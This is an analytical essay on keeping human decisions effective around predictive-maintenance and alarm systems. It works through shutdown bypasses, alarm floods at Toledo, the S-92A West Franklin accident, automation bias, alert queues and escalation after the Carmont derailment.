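Two shutdown systems can also lose their independence at the valve they both control. At Hammerfest LNG, an Equinor plant that cools natural gas into a liquid for export, Havtil found shut-off valves that took closing signals from both the emergency shutdown system and the process shutdown system. Each valve had only one solenoid, the electrical part that acts on them. If the solenoid sticks, neither system can close the valve. Equinor had granted itself a permanent exemption for this, and then left the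 exemption out of its evaluations of the plant's technical condition.

A trip must also act without anyone's approval, because the person who would approve it may be busy, absent or hoping the problem will pass. The advisory software can recommend an earlier stop, but it should not be able to delay a trip or change its limit.

False trips are costly, and people who run plants may want a model to filter them out. Engineers can reduce them without letting software block a trip. One common method is to install three separate sensors and trip when at least two detect danger. If each sensor has a 1% chance of having failed when needed, the chance that at least two have failed is about 0.03%. If each has a 2% chance of reading falsely high in a given year, the chance of a false trip is about 0.1%. The plant misses fewer dangers and has fewer false trips than it would with one sensor, as long as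 the sensors don't all fail from the same cause.

### The arithmetic of a bypass

A bypass is usually short, so it is easy to underestimate how much protection the plant loses.

Engineers measure a safety function by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when a dangerous condition arises. Suppose a trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. A fault stays hidden for about six months before a test finds it, so the trip is out of order for 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time.

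The standards sort such functions into safety integrity levels, or SILs. The average failure probability is between 0.001 and 0.01 for a SIL 2 function and between 0.01 and 0.1 for a SIL 1 function. At 0.005, this trip is in the middle of the SIL 2 band.

Now suppose that technicians bypass the trip for 72 hours a year while the plant is running, with nothing in its place. A year has 8,760 hours, so the trip is certain to fail for 72 / 8,760, or 0.82%, of the time. The average becomes

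0.0082 × 1 + 0.9918 × 0.005 = 0.013

Three days of bypass have taken the trip out of the SIL 2 band, which it can stay within only if it is bypassed for no more than 44 hours a year. If a dangerous condition arises once every ten years, the expected accident rate has risen from once in 2,000 years to once in about 760.

| Bypass | Average failure probability | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
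| 72 hours, nothing in its place | 0.013 | SIL 1 |
| 72 hours, with a substitute that works 9 times in 10 | 0.006 | SIL 2 |
| 72 hours, nothing in its place, danger five times as likely during the bypass | 0.045 | SIL 1 |

The third row shows why a compensating measure is worthwhile. The measure could be an operator whose only task is to watch the pressure gauge, with a stop button beside her. She is far less reliable than the trip, but she has to replace it for only three days.

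The last row may be the most realistic. Technicians tend to bypass protection during tests, repairs and start-ups, when the process is less stable than usual, and a yearly average gives those hours the same weight as any others. The average also does not show that, during the bypass, the trip is 200 times as likely to fail as normal.

### Blocked safety functions at Hammerfest

These calculations require knowing which functions are bypassed and for how long. Havtil (2025) audited Hammerfest LNG in February 2025 and found seven breaches of its regulations. The first concerned Equinor's overview of bypassed safety functions, called "blocked" at the plant.

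Technicians could block parts of the shutdown systems from a separate workstation outside the control room. Depending on how they did it, the block might not appear on the operators' screens. Operators couldn't remove these blocks from the control room. Outside the day shift, they had to phone an on-call technician, who had to come in.

The plant kept a log of blocks that did not appear on the screens. When the auditors visited, it had 90 entries, several of them two to three years old. A second log, for blocks that did appear, ran to 20 pages, and some of its entries were five years old. It also included events that weren't blocks. A filter could remove these, but few people in the control room knew about it.

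The rule that Equinor broke, Havtil's *§ 42 Safety systems*, requires a company to decide in advance how it will compensate for a disabled safety system and to apply those measures as quickly as possible. The measures can include a full shutdown. Everyone concerned must also know the status of the safety systems at all times.

The audit doesn't link the blocks to any accident. But an operator who doesn't know that a trip is blocked will wait for it to act, and an engineer who defers a repair may be counting on that same trip. Each decision might be sensible by itself, but together they could leave a worn machine with no protection.

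Havtil also found that sensors and valves in several groups of safety equipment had failed more often in tests than the plant's design assumed. In the example above, a trip that develops faults twice as often as assumed has an average failure probability of 0.01, which is the SIL 2 limit, even if nobody ever bypasses it.

A time limit on each bypass would help with the old entries. Herrmann describes how some truck drivers switch off their emergency braking system because it reacts when a car merges close in front of them, and then forget to switch it on again. He proposes a button that suspends the system for a preset time and signals when it is active again. In a plant, protection that came back on automatically while a technician had the sensor disconnected could trip the compressor for no reason. An alarm when the time runs out would be better there, with a rule that only a new approval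 can extend the bypass.

### The right to stop work

In a stop-work policy, a company promises workers that they can stop work without permission and will not be punished if they turn out to be wrong. Most large companies now have such a policy, but workers stop work less often than one would expect from it.

EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011) describes a survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. Although 97% said their company allowed them to stop unsafe work, respondents reported stepping in only 39% of the time when they saw something unsafe. About a quarter said they usually held back because the other person would become defensive or angry, and a fifth because it would make no difference. Few blamed their supervisors. The survey is old and self-reported, and the consultancy behind it sells the kind of intervention training it recommends.

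Other research puts less weight on the individual. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping work depends on the circumstances around the job as well as on a worker's willingness.

For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), the lead researcher went out with six repair crews at a water utility over three months to observe their work, and found that they routinely stopped jobs. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew, for example because the job needed better equipment or more people, or would outlast the shift. They didn't think of this as a safety decision, and nobody asked them to justify it.

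Safety checklists rarely had the same effect. All but one of the crews said some items on their checklists were impossible to meet. They carried on because the next crew would have faced the same item. The researcher saw only one job stop over a checklist requirement, when an operator realised the leak was inside a railway corridor and asked for a rail observer. Stopping led to a safer way of doing that job.

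Havinga and colleagues therefore advise companies to give workers another way to finish the job, instead of relying on policies and assertiveness training. This is good advice, but it comes from one utility where most of the stops had little to do with danger. A compressor operator also has no second crew to take over the machine. The closest equivalents are a standby compressor, a reduced load, or a safe idle state while people work out what is wrong. An operator with one of these available doesn't have to choose between carrying on and shutting down the plant.

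The researchers also point out that a stop-work policy can become a duty to stop, which lets a company hold workers accountable after an accident. A policy meant to protect workers could then produce the kind of misplaced blame that Elish describes.

### Alarms and stopping at the Toledo refinery

A fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. It showed that a written right to stop work may achieve little during an emergency. The alarms were conventional, with fixed limits, and no machine learning was involved. But operators would have the same difficulty recognising when to stop in a plant with predictive software, which adds its own messages to those they already receive.

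In *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, found that the refinery's systems recorded 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours around the accident, or about 52 per ten minutes. A person cannot effectively handle more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The board concluded that this flood delayed responses to critical alarms and led to errors. It also concluded that less overloaded operators might have noticed in time that naphtha, a flammable liquid, was flowing into a drum meant for fuel gas.

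The refinery's procedures gave all employees the right and responsibility to stop unsafe work, and some procedures also gave qualified operators full authority to shut down their unit. Some staff told investigators they had used stop-work authority before.

That morning, an operator standing beside a unit in trouble radioed several warnings within two minutes. "Somebody needs to make a call out here ASAP," he said. He also asked for permission to close off a pressure safety valve, which would have bypassed that protection. Nobody appears to have explicitly invoked stop-work authority. About 25 minutes after the warnings, a small pipe fitting broke off and the unit leaked. The unit's emergency shutdown came too late to prevent the leak and led to further problems across the refinery.

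In the evening, one control-room operator still thought the situation was a "normal upset" that the crew could control. Naphtha began to enter the fuel gas drum at about 6:09 pm and reached the first furnace about 11 minutes later. At 6:27, the shift's refinery coordinator ordered the whole refinery to shut down. By then there was too much liquid in the system. While trying to empty the drum, the two workers released naphtha onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire at 6:46.

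The operator's confidence may have been consistent with his experience. Suppose, for illustration, that operators bring 49 out of 50 serious upsets under control without a shutdown, and that a shutdown costs $2 million. An operator who has been through 30 such upsets then has a 55% chance of never having seen one end badly. Shutting down is still the right choice, because the Toledo accident caused about $597 million in property damage, and a 1-in-50 chance of that is an expected loss of almost $12 million, even before counting the deaths. Experience alone can't teach operators when to stop if the bad outcome is this rare.

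A plant can help by deciding in advance when to stop. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended guidance on when an abnormal situation is becoming too difficult to manage and what to do then. One option is to circulate the liquid within a unit instead of processing more of it, much like the safe idle state suggested for the compressor. The board listed the failure to shut down or circulate, "through the use of Stop Work Authority or otherwise", among the contributing causes.

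The board also called stop-work authority a "last resort" because it requires one person to contradict a group during a crisis. The refinery had no automatic function to close the naphtha valve when the level in the tower feeding the drum rose too high. According to the board, such a function would have stopped the overflow without relying on anyone to respond to an alarm.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report* (2025), the refinery's new owner has since written a stop-work procedure with the union's help and trained employees and contractors in it. The procedure gives examples of situations, including abnormal ones, in which people should consider stopping work. These examples may be more useful than restating the right to stop work, which the operators already had in writing in 2022.

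## Whether the person in charge can notice and act in time

The authority to override a recommendation or stop a machine only helps if the person who has it knows something is wrong. On 27 December 2016, an engineer in Aberdeen had the authority to keep a helicopter on the ground, and the chart on his screen showed readings that would have justified doing so. He released the helicopter, and the next morning its crew lost control while landing on a North Sea platform.

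### The helicopter at West Franklin

A Sikorsky S-92A helicopter was carrying offshore workers with a failing bearing in the mechanism that changes the angle of its tail rotor blades. The tail rotor stops the helicopter's body from spinning, and the pilot turns left or right by changing the blade angle with foot pedals. Vibration sensors had detected the fault the day before, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018). The monitoring system compared each reading with the helicopter's own average and had a limit of 1.75 times that average. It didn't use machine learning, but someone reading an AI's output can face the same problems of late data, confusing displays and forgotten intentions.

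| Time | Event | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December, after 6.9 operating hours | First reading above the limit | Nothing |
| 3.5 operating hours later | Return to Aberdeen, where engineers download the data | Nothing yet |
| Evening | An engineer checks the charts | Two engineers suspect a high reading but can't find it |
| About 11:45 pm | He signs the helicopter back into service | He has forgotten his suspicion |
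| 28 December, 7:22 am | Take-off; 9 of the 12 readings on the first leg are above the limit | Nothing |
| 8:42 am | The helicopter swings 45° while lifting off from the Elgin platform | The crew blame the wind |
| 8:48 am | Loss of control at West Franklin | The crew recognise a tail rotor fault |
| 1:11 pm | A support team in Norway calls Aberdeen about the readings from 27 December | The cause becomes clear |

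The engineer, whom the investigators call Engineer A, first checked the main monitoring software, where everything was green. He then opened a separate tool for the tail rotor gearbox. This tool gave no alert when a reading passed the limit, so he had to spot it on a chart. The chart covered 82 days, and the two largest readings came from the last hour, less than 0.05% of its width. The higher one was about 17 times the normal level. The chart had extended its vertical scale to fit that reading, which moved the red limit line from its usual place near the top to near the bottom.

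Engineer A noticed the line. He and a colleague, Engineer B, thought it probably meant a high reading and tried to zoom in, but the chart would not enlarge. In the main software, a user could zoom in by dragging the mouse to the right and either down or up, but in the separate tool, dragging up and to the right zoomed out. The manual and the training covered only the downward drag. After several attempts, the engineers began to think the software had a glitch.

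Engineer B went back to his own work. Engineer A was still uneasy and made a mental note to tell his supervisor before signing the release. He then spent the evening on the helicopter's scheduled checks and forgot. The police had called him home during the shift about an attempted break-in, and the investigators think this also distracted him. He could have phoned the support team at any hour, but the procedure was to contact it about alerts, and the tool had not produced one.

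The crew had no way to see the readings. When the helicopter swung right at Elgin, the commander pressed the left pedal all the way down and landed again. He tried again less than half a minute later, found the controls responded normally, and left for West Franklin, five minutes away. "I thought there was something wrong with the tail rotor there," he said on the way. According to the AAIB, the decision to continue resulted from plan continuation bias, an unconscious tendency to stick to a plan when conditions change.

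The helicopter began to spin about four feet above the deck at West Franklin. It turned through 187° and stopped near the edge. None of the 11 people on board was hurt. If the crew had lost control earlier in the flight, the helicopter would most likely have come down in the sea.

### Four hours of warning

The warning interval, or P–F interval, was five operating hours, about four of them in the air. The first 3.5 hours had passed by the time the helicopter returned to base, where an engineer could download the data. It had landed twice on the way, but nobody downloaded the data at those stops. The remaining 1.5 hours passed during the next morning's flight.

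The operator required a download at least every five flying hours, which was stricter than the UK limit of 25. Even so, it was partly luck that the readings reached an engineer before the bearing failed. Suppose the first high reading is equally likely to come at any point between two downloads, and someone reads each download immediately. With four hours of warning, the chance of a download before the failure is 4/5, or 80%, if downloads are five hours apart. The chance falls to 40% if they are ten hours apart and 16% if they are 25 hours apart.

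When the manufacturer reanalysed the data, lowering the limit gave no more than the existing four hours of warning. New indicators and algorithms extended the warning to just over 16 flying hours, enough for at least three downloads at five-hour intervals. But the manufacturer developed them after the accident, and they may give less warning if another bearing fails differently.

### The dispute over warning the crew

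In March 2018, the AAIB recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require near real-time analysis of vibration data, so that crews could see any reading above the limit, at least before take-off and after landing. The investigators concluded that this would have given the West Franklin crew at least two chances to call off the flight.

EASA responded with new guidance in December 2024. Its *CS-29 Amdt 12* distinguishes two kinds of cockpit warning, both optional for manufacturers. "Real-time" warnings appear in flight and call for immediate or nearly immediate action, while "near real-time" warnings appear only before take-off or after landing. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2024/009/R* (2024) presents the decision as addressing the West Franklin recommendation but also states that compliance with the underlying specification is not mandatory.

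EASA makes a good case against relying on vibration monitoring systems for in-flight warnings to land immediately. It is very hard to show that such a system is reliable enough, and a false warning over the North Sea could lead a pilot to ditch a sound helicopter. EASA wants designers to prevent the failures that would require an immediate landing. It does accept less urgent in-flight warnings, such as instructions to reduce power or to land as soon as practicable.

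The investigators agreed about the difficulty, so they had asked only for warnings on the ground. EASA declined to require warnings either in flight or on the ground. Its rulemaking group, which included all the manufacturers of large helicopters, considered a requirement for either "not justified and potentially counterproductive". The AAIB rated this response "Not Adequate" in its record of the exchange, *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (updated on 16 January 2026), and closed the recommendation because EASA plans no further action.

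EASA's reply explains the danger of in-flight warnings, but not how a warning on the ground would be counterproductive. One possible reason is cost. In EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-03* (2024), GPMS International, which makes monitoring systems, argues that cockpit alerts would add expense for little benefit because modern systems can warn of a fault more than 50 hours ahead. It also fears that expensive rules would discourage operators from fitting any monitoring, though this applies less to larger passenger helicopters in the UK, which have had to carry such systems since 1999. The 50-hour figure is also a supplier's description of what its technology can do. In two earlier accidents involving EC225 helicopters, the warning came less than five flying hours before the failure, much as at West Franklin.

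False warnings are a better objection. After the accident, operators inspected 253 S-92As and removed 19 of the shafts that hold this bearing, 10 of them because of a vibration reading above the limit. Only one of the 19 bearings showed unusual wear, so at least nine of the 10 high readings came from bearings that weren't unusually worn. A similar warning on an offshore platform could strand the helicopter until engineers arrived.

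The break-even rule for alarm thresholds shows why the two kinds of warning need separate answers. Suppose a stranded helicopter costs $200,000 and a crash costs $200 million (both figures are invented). Staying on the deck is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is above 0.1%, so a warning that is wrong 99 times in 100 is still worth acting on. In flight, acting on the warning may mean ditching. If a ditching does a tenth as much harm as a crash on average, the threshold is 10%, a hundred times as high.

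On these arguments, EASA is right to be cautious about warnings in flight, but the investigators have the stronger case about warnings on the ground. There is also a precedent in the EC225, whose manufacturer added a cockpit indication, after the two accidents, for the specific reading that had revealed the fault. The AAIB's other example, the Royal Navy's Sea Kings, is weaker because, although crews could see some vibration warnings after landing, gearbox readings still had to go through a computer on the ground.

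The two agencies did settle a second recommendation, which called for research into more frequent measurements. The S-92A's system sampled the tail rotor sensor about 2% of the time in cruise. EASA replied in December 2025 that modern systems already complete a measurement cycle within minutes and that the main obstacle is the need for steady flight. The AAIB accepted this.

### Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

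The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check software for security flaws, draws on older research on people to distinguish two kinds of error. An engineer makes an error of commission if she replaces a sound bearing because the software recommended it, and an error of omission if she misses a worn bearing because the software raised no alert.

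Complacency is a related problem, in which people check the automation less because it has usually been right. They can also lose skill, though more slowly. An analyst who stops reading raw vibration data may eventually be unable to tell when the software has misread it.

The engineers in Aberdeen, by contrast, distrusted a correct chart because they had found an innocent explanation for its odd appearance. Too little trust can therefore lead to the same outcome as too much, and telling staff to be more sceptical of software would not have helped here.

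The safety report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Experts can also show automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

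Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their own jobs, however. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. The effect was much weaker in studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work, and these included all four that found no bias.

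The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and its effect may depend on the task, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, suggests. There is less evidence on loss of skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a subject well, although they had learned the least. That work is about learning something new, so it is only indirect evidence that an experienced analyst would lose skill.

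### Havtil on human monitoring

*Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, by the Norwegian regulator Havtil, reports that many companies rely on a constant human presence to monitor AI and intervene if it fails. Havtil considers this overconfident. People who monitor automation for long periods tend to lose track of what is happening, and they become less able to intervene.

The finding comes from a paper by three of the regulator's staff, Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who drew on audits and meetings with companies since 2018. Many managers and developers told them a system would be safe because there would always be humans in the loop, but the projects rarely involved specialists in human performance. Some projects included future users, but often late, or only to discuss normal operations rather than accidents. Developers also tended to plan for one person using one system,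 while a control room has several people using many systems at once.

These are a regulator's impressions, and the paper doesn't give the number of companies that had each problem. No company had reported an AI incident to Havtil, but this is weak evidence of safety because the industry had no criteria for reporting one.

### How a queue uses up the warning

Even an alert, skilled analyst can be too late if there is too much to read. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes per alert on average, so she can handle 12 an hour. If 10 arrive each hour, she has 10 minutes an hour to spare, but she will still finish the average alert 30 minutes after it arrives, because it usually has to wait behind others.

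This result assumes that alerts arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. The time each one takes also varies randomly, with many short cases and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The analyst works without breaks and takes alerts in order of arrival. If she can handle *m* alerts an hour and *a* arrive, the average time in hours is then

T = 1 / (m − a)

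| Alerts per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to clear an alert | Alerts that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 0.2% |
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes | 2% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 37% |

Going from 10 to 11 alerts an hour doubles the average time. At 12 an hour the queue grows without limit, although in theory she can handle exactly that many. If every alert took exactly five minutes, the averages would be lower, at 17.5 minutes for 10 an hour and 32.5 for 11, but the extra alert would still nearly double the time.

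Real alerts often cluster more than randomly timed ones would, because one fault can set off several sensors at once. The East Palestine analyst had alarms from three other trains at the same time. A manager who looks only at the average workload will see an analyst with spare time and may give her another plant to watch.

Sorting alerts by urgency can help. If one in ten is urgent and the analyst always takes those next, the average time for urgent alerts falls from 30 minutes to about 10, while the average for the others rises only to about 32. But the software has to identify the urgent ones. Sorting would not have helped at West Franklin, because the readings never triggered an alert.

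### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reducing the number of alerts has the clearest effect on delay. In the queue above, removing two of the 10 alerts an hour halves the average time. Fewer alerts may also preserve trust, since false alarms often lead people to stop using automation. But raising the limit to reduce alerts can hide real faults, as in the pump example. Fixing the source of false alerts takes longer but doesn't hide real faults. In 2015, the S-92A's manufacturer raised the limit in its newer software from 1.75 to 2.5 because of numerous false alerts, which were caused by a manufacturing problem it has since solved. After the accident, it put the limit back to 1.75.

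The accident provides good evidence for better displays, and experiments provide some. The newer S-92A software opened with a list of every reading above its limit, so an engineer no longer had to find them on a chart. It had been available since May 2015, but the operator was still only trying it out because the manufacturer had not yet revised the maintenance manual. The new screen removes the step at which both engineers failed, though nobody has shown that it would have prevented the accident. A display could also keep an unresolved question on the release form, so that nobody has to remember it.

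Adding explanations to the display is less certain to help. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This fits the labelling experiment, in which people corrected fewer errors when correcting took more effort. A button that opens the last hour of raw vibration data at a readable scale may therefore help more than a paragraph on why the software flagged the bearing as worn.

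After the accident, the helicopter's operator added a check by another licensed engineer before release. Engineer A had already consulted Engineer B, but they looked at the same chart, both failed to zoom in, and strengthened each other's belief in a glitch. The team in Norway reviewed the data separately and found the high readings, but the helicopter had already taken off. A second reviewer should therefore start from the data, without hearing the first engineer's theory, and finish before the release.

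If one analyst receives 10 alerts an hour and needs five minutes for each, an alert takes an average of 30 minutes to clear, including the wait. If a second analyst shares the queue, the average falls to about six minutes. If she instead spends five minutes rechecking each alert after the first analyst has finished, it rises to 60 minutes. A monitoring centre with two analysts should probably let them share the routine alerts and save the second check for machines that could hurt someone.

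Asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's is the way to reduce over-reliance that has the most direct experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the "cognitive forcing functions" that reduce over-reliance. This method also takes time. If writing down a first judgment adds only 30 seconds per alert, the average time at 10 alerts an hour rises from 30 minutes to 66. And it doesn't reduce errors of omission if the analyst only looks at machines the software flags. To address this, a plant could have her judge a few machines without alerts each day before she sees their scores.

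None of these methods is sure to work. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tested ways to help people judge the output of an AI they know is usually right, found that giving useful help is not simple. Effects can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later gradually returned to their earlier habits. A plant that tests a new procedure for a month should therefore test it again a year later.

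The case for drills is based more on reasoning than on trials. The West Franklin crew had an emergency checklist that called for an immediate landing and shutdown after an uncontrolled swing, but they never opened it because they didn't suspect a fault. A drill in which people are told there is an emergency would not have prepared them to recognise one. Pilots very rarely need full pedal, and the manufacturer found that they had used it in every earlier failure of this bearing. Crews could practise treating the use of full pedal as a reason to stay on the deck. The bearing is already badly worn by then, so this is a last chance to stop and can't replace an earlier warning.

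Drills can also measure whether people notice the software's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes measuring automation bias by counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment. A plant could give its analysts 50 old cases with known outcomes, record their answers, and then show them the software's advice, with some deliberate mistakes. If an analyst was initially right in 20 of the cases with bad advice and then followed the advice in six of them, it misled her 30% of the time. The plant should also include faults that the software missed, and slip a few test cases into an ordinary busy shift, because people who know they are being tested will look harder than usual.

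## Escalation when nobody clearly owns the decision

Even when an analyst reads an alert in time and understands it correctly, the machine can still run to failure because nobody is responsible for deciding what to do. An escalation procedure passes the decision from role to role, with a time limit for each and a default action if nobody decides.

### Where ownership gets lost

Ownership of a decision tends to get lost where one organisation or team hands over to another. For instance, an equipment maker knows how its compressors usually fail, but the operator has the readings from its own machine. If the maker sends a bulletin advising owners to check a bearing, it may consider its job done, while the operator waits to hear whether the bulletin applies to its compressor.

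A decision can go unmade even when a remote monitoring centre and a site share a screen, because each sees that the other has opened the alert and has some reason to think the other is dealing with it. At a shift change, the outgoing supervisor may tell the incoming one that someone is "keeping an eye on" the compressor, but not that somebody has to decide by 3 am whether to stop it.

A gap in responsibility between a contractor and the owner of the equipment can last for years. One example, which did not involve machine learning, is the derailment of a passenger train near Carmont, in Aberdeenshire, on 12 August 2020. The train hit gravel that heavy rain had washed out of a drain onto the track, and it derailed at 73 mph. The driver, the conductor and a passenger died, and the other six people on board were injured.

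The UK's independent Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) traced the drain's history in *Derailment of a passenger train at Carmont, Aberdeenshire* (2022). The contractor Carillion built the drain in 2011 and 2012 for Network Rail, which owns the track. The finished work differed from the design, most importantly in having a low ridge of earth that channelled water onto a short stretch of gravel. RAIB found no evidence that anyone told Network Rail or the designer about the ridge.

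Nobody then entered the upper part of the drain in Network Rail's maintenance database, so nobody scheduled inspections of it. The investigators found no sign of any inspections between March 2013 and the accident. Of the 11 drainage projects they sampled, five had never reached the asset management system. Failure-prediction software couldn't monitor equipment that is missing from the records either.

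An early warning also came in December 2012, when the landowner photographed slight erosion of the gravel after heavy rain. He said he passed the picture to Carillion or Network Rail, but RAIB found no record that either received it or acted on it. Inspections might not have prevented the accident, because the damage was small and an inspector might not have ordered a repair. But the erosion was a reason to consult the designer, and nobody was responsible for doing so.

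### Why more recipients may not help

Sending an alert to more people is a common precaution, but each of them may then feel less responsible for answering it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment, in which students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others.

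The other listeners were only recordings, but it is easy to work out what would have happened if they had been real. If each of five people has a 31% chance of responding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one responds is

1 − 0.69⁵ = 84%

If two people each have an independent 62% chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 86%. On these figures, the victim would have been no better off with five listeners than with one.

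The bystander effect may differ between engineers and the students in laboratory experiments, because engineers have assigned jobs and know one another. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled decades of such experiments in *The Bystander-Effect* and found the effect weaker in dangerous emergencies. A slow rise in vibration doesn't look like an emergency to most people, so a plant that emails five engineers about it may be no safer than one that phones a single named engineer.

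### How two teams waited for each other at Carmont

On the morning of the Carmont derailment, two teams each expected the other to act first. Route control, the Glasgow control room that managed Scotland's railway, could order trains to slow down. A separate team of geotechnical engineers looked after slopes and their drainage.

Two days earlier, the engineers had warned route control that a heavy enough storm could affect any slope. They offered to identify slopes at risk if the controllers reported a problem, and meanwhile checked the weather service a couple of times a day. The controllers focused on a list of known high-risk sites, which didn't include Carmont, and were reluctant to act elsewhere without specific evidence.

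In June, one control-room manager had objected to a similar arrangement for bridges. He wrote that a single incident controller covered each half of Scotland and could not pick out threatened structures at short notice during a crisis. The control room added a person at a "weather desk" for the next storm. He referred to his objection again in August, but nobody staffed the desk that time.

| Time | Event |
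|---|---|
| 5:00 am | Only one major route in central and eastern Scotland remains unaffected by the weather |
| 7:00 am | A weather station 8.5 miles from the site has recorded 41.6 mm of rain in an hour |
| 7:01 am | The train stops south of Carmont because of a landslip ahead |
| 7:18 am | Route control tells the signaller to send it back north |
| 8:30 am | About 45 mm of rain has fallen at the site of the drain |
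| 9:00 am | Route control knows of four floods and landslips within 11 miles |
| 9:28 am | The signaller lets the train go |
| 9:37 am | The train derails |
| 10:12 am | A senior command team starts work |

Before leaving, the driver asked whether there was a speed restriction. The signaller told him that the line was fine and he could travel at normal speed. Both men followed the rules, which called for caution only if the signaller knew of or suspected an obstruction on that stretch. Route control had far more information about the storm, but no procedure required it to slow the train.

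Another driver that morning was told to go slowly, but only by chance. While discussing arrangements for his train's return from Laurencekirk, a controller and a signaller realised it had been standing there for over an hour and decided to caution him. The instruction made no difference, because he came upon a landslip shortly after leaving the station and stopped.

A fixed trigger would have been more reliable. After the accident, Network Rail began slowing trains wherever more than 40 mm of rain falls in three hours. Rainfall at the weather station had passed that limit by 7:00 am, almost two and a half hours before the train left, and radar data show that rainfall at the site had passed it by 8:30. In 2015, Network Rail had bought a weather service that could send such alerts for any point on the network, but nobody had set the thresholds.

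Help for the controllers also came too late. The night-shift manager considered calling in senior managers, which the railway calls "gold command", but judged that the need would have eased by the time they were ready. The day shift did call them, and they started work 35 minutes after the derailment. RAIB considers it only possible that extra staff would have led anyone to slow the train.

The remedies have taken years. In a May 2025 letter from Britain's rail regulator, Stewart (2025, *RAIB Report*) listed eight of the investigators' recommendations as still open. Stewart closed two in October. RAIB's *Safe management of weather related events* (2026) still ranks weather-related events among the most important safety issues facing the railway.

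### The parts of an escalation procedure

Suppose the software forecasts that the gas plant's only compressor will fail within three days, and nobody has accepted the recommendation to replace the bearing. An escalation procedure for this case could have seven parts:

| Part | Rule for the compressor |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Nobody has accepted the recommendation one hour after the diagnosis |
| Provisional owner | The reliability engineer on call |
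| Time limit | Four hours for each role, and a final clock time for the decision |
| Next role | Duty maintenance manager, then plant manager |
| Default action | The operator reduces the load |
| Route for dissent | Anyone with relevant evidence can phone whoever holds the decision |
| Closure | A named person records the decision, and someone confirms that the work or other action has happened |

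The trigger for escalation should be something a clock or sensor can detect. A rule like "escalate if in doubt" depends on busy people noticing that they are unsure, and at Carmont the people who most needed help were too busy to arrange it.

The provisional owner is responsible for the decision until another named person accepts it. If she isn't the right person to make it, she has to find out who is. In the meantime, she can take reversible steps such as reserving a spare bearing. Sending an email doesn't release her, because it doesn't show that anyone received the message. The landowner at Carmont, for example, believed he had passed on his photograph.

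People who object to a decision need a separate way to escalate, because the normal route may go through someone who disagrees with them. If a technician has measured a bearing and thinks it will fail tonight, she shouldn't need the maintenance manager's permission to tell the plant manager. Whoever decides should record an answer to the objection and, if there is time, do so before taking any step that can't be undone.

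### How long each role can have

The time for a decision is what remains of the warning interval after everything else. If that interval is 72 hours, and the plant needs 4 to detect the fault, 8 to diagnose it and 36 to carry out the work, it has

72 − 4 − 8 − 36 = 24 hours

to find an owner and decide. That leaves no room for a late delivery or a seized bolt. If the repair sometimes takes eight hours longer than planned, the plant should keep eight hours in reserve, which leaves 16.

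Suppose each role gets *t* hours to decide, and it takes *h* hours to reach and brief the next one. With *D* hours available, the number of roles that can consider the matter is

n = (D + h) / (t + h), rounded down

With four hours per role and one hour per handover, 16 hours are enough for three roles, or two escalations. The table shows how easily that changes:

| Situation | Hours to decide | Roles that fit |
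|---|---|---|
| The plan above, with eight hours in reserve | 16 | 3 |
| Nothing in reserve | 24 | 5 |
| Diagnosis takes 18 hours instead of 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Staff fetch parts and assemble a crew before the decision, which saves 12 hours | 28 | 5 |
| The warning interval is 58 hours instead of 72 | 2 | None |

The length of the chain must therefore depend on the time left. If diagnosis has taken ten extra hours, the engineer should skip the maintenance manager and go straight to someone who can decide. In the last row, nobody has time to deliberate, so the operator should apply the default action at once while others catch up.

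Preparing the repair in advance saves more time than hurrying the managers. If the plant later decides against the repair, it has wasted a delivery charge and some of the crew's time.

The 72-hour figure should also be cautious, because many bearings will fail sooner than the average. An interval that nine in ten past faults exceeded is a better choice than the average, if there are enough records to estimate it.

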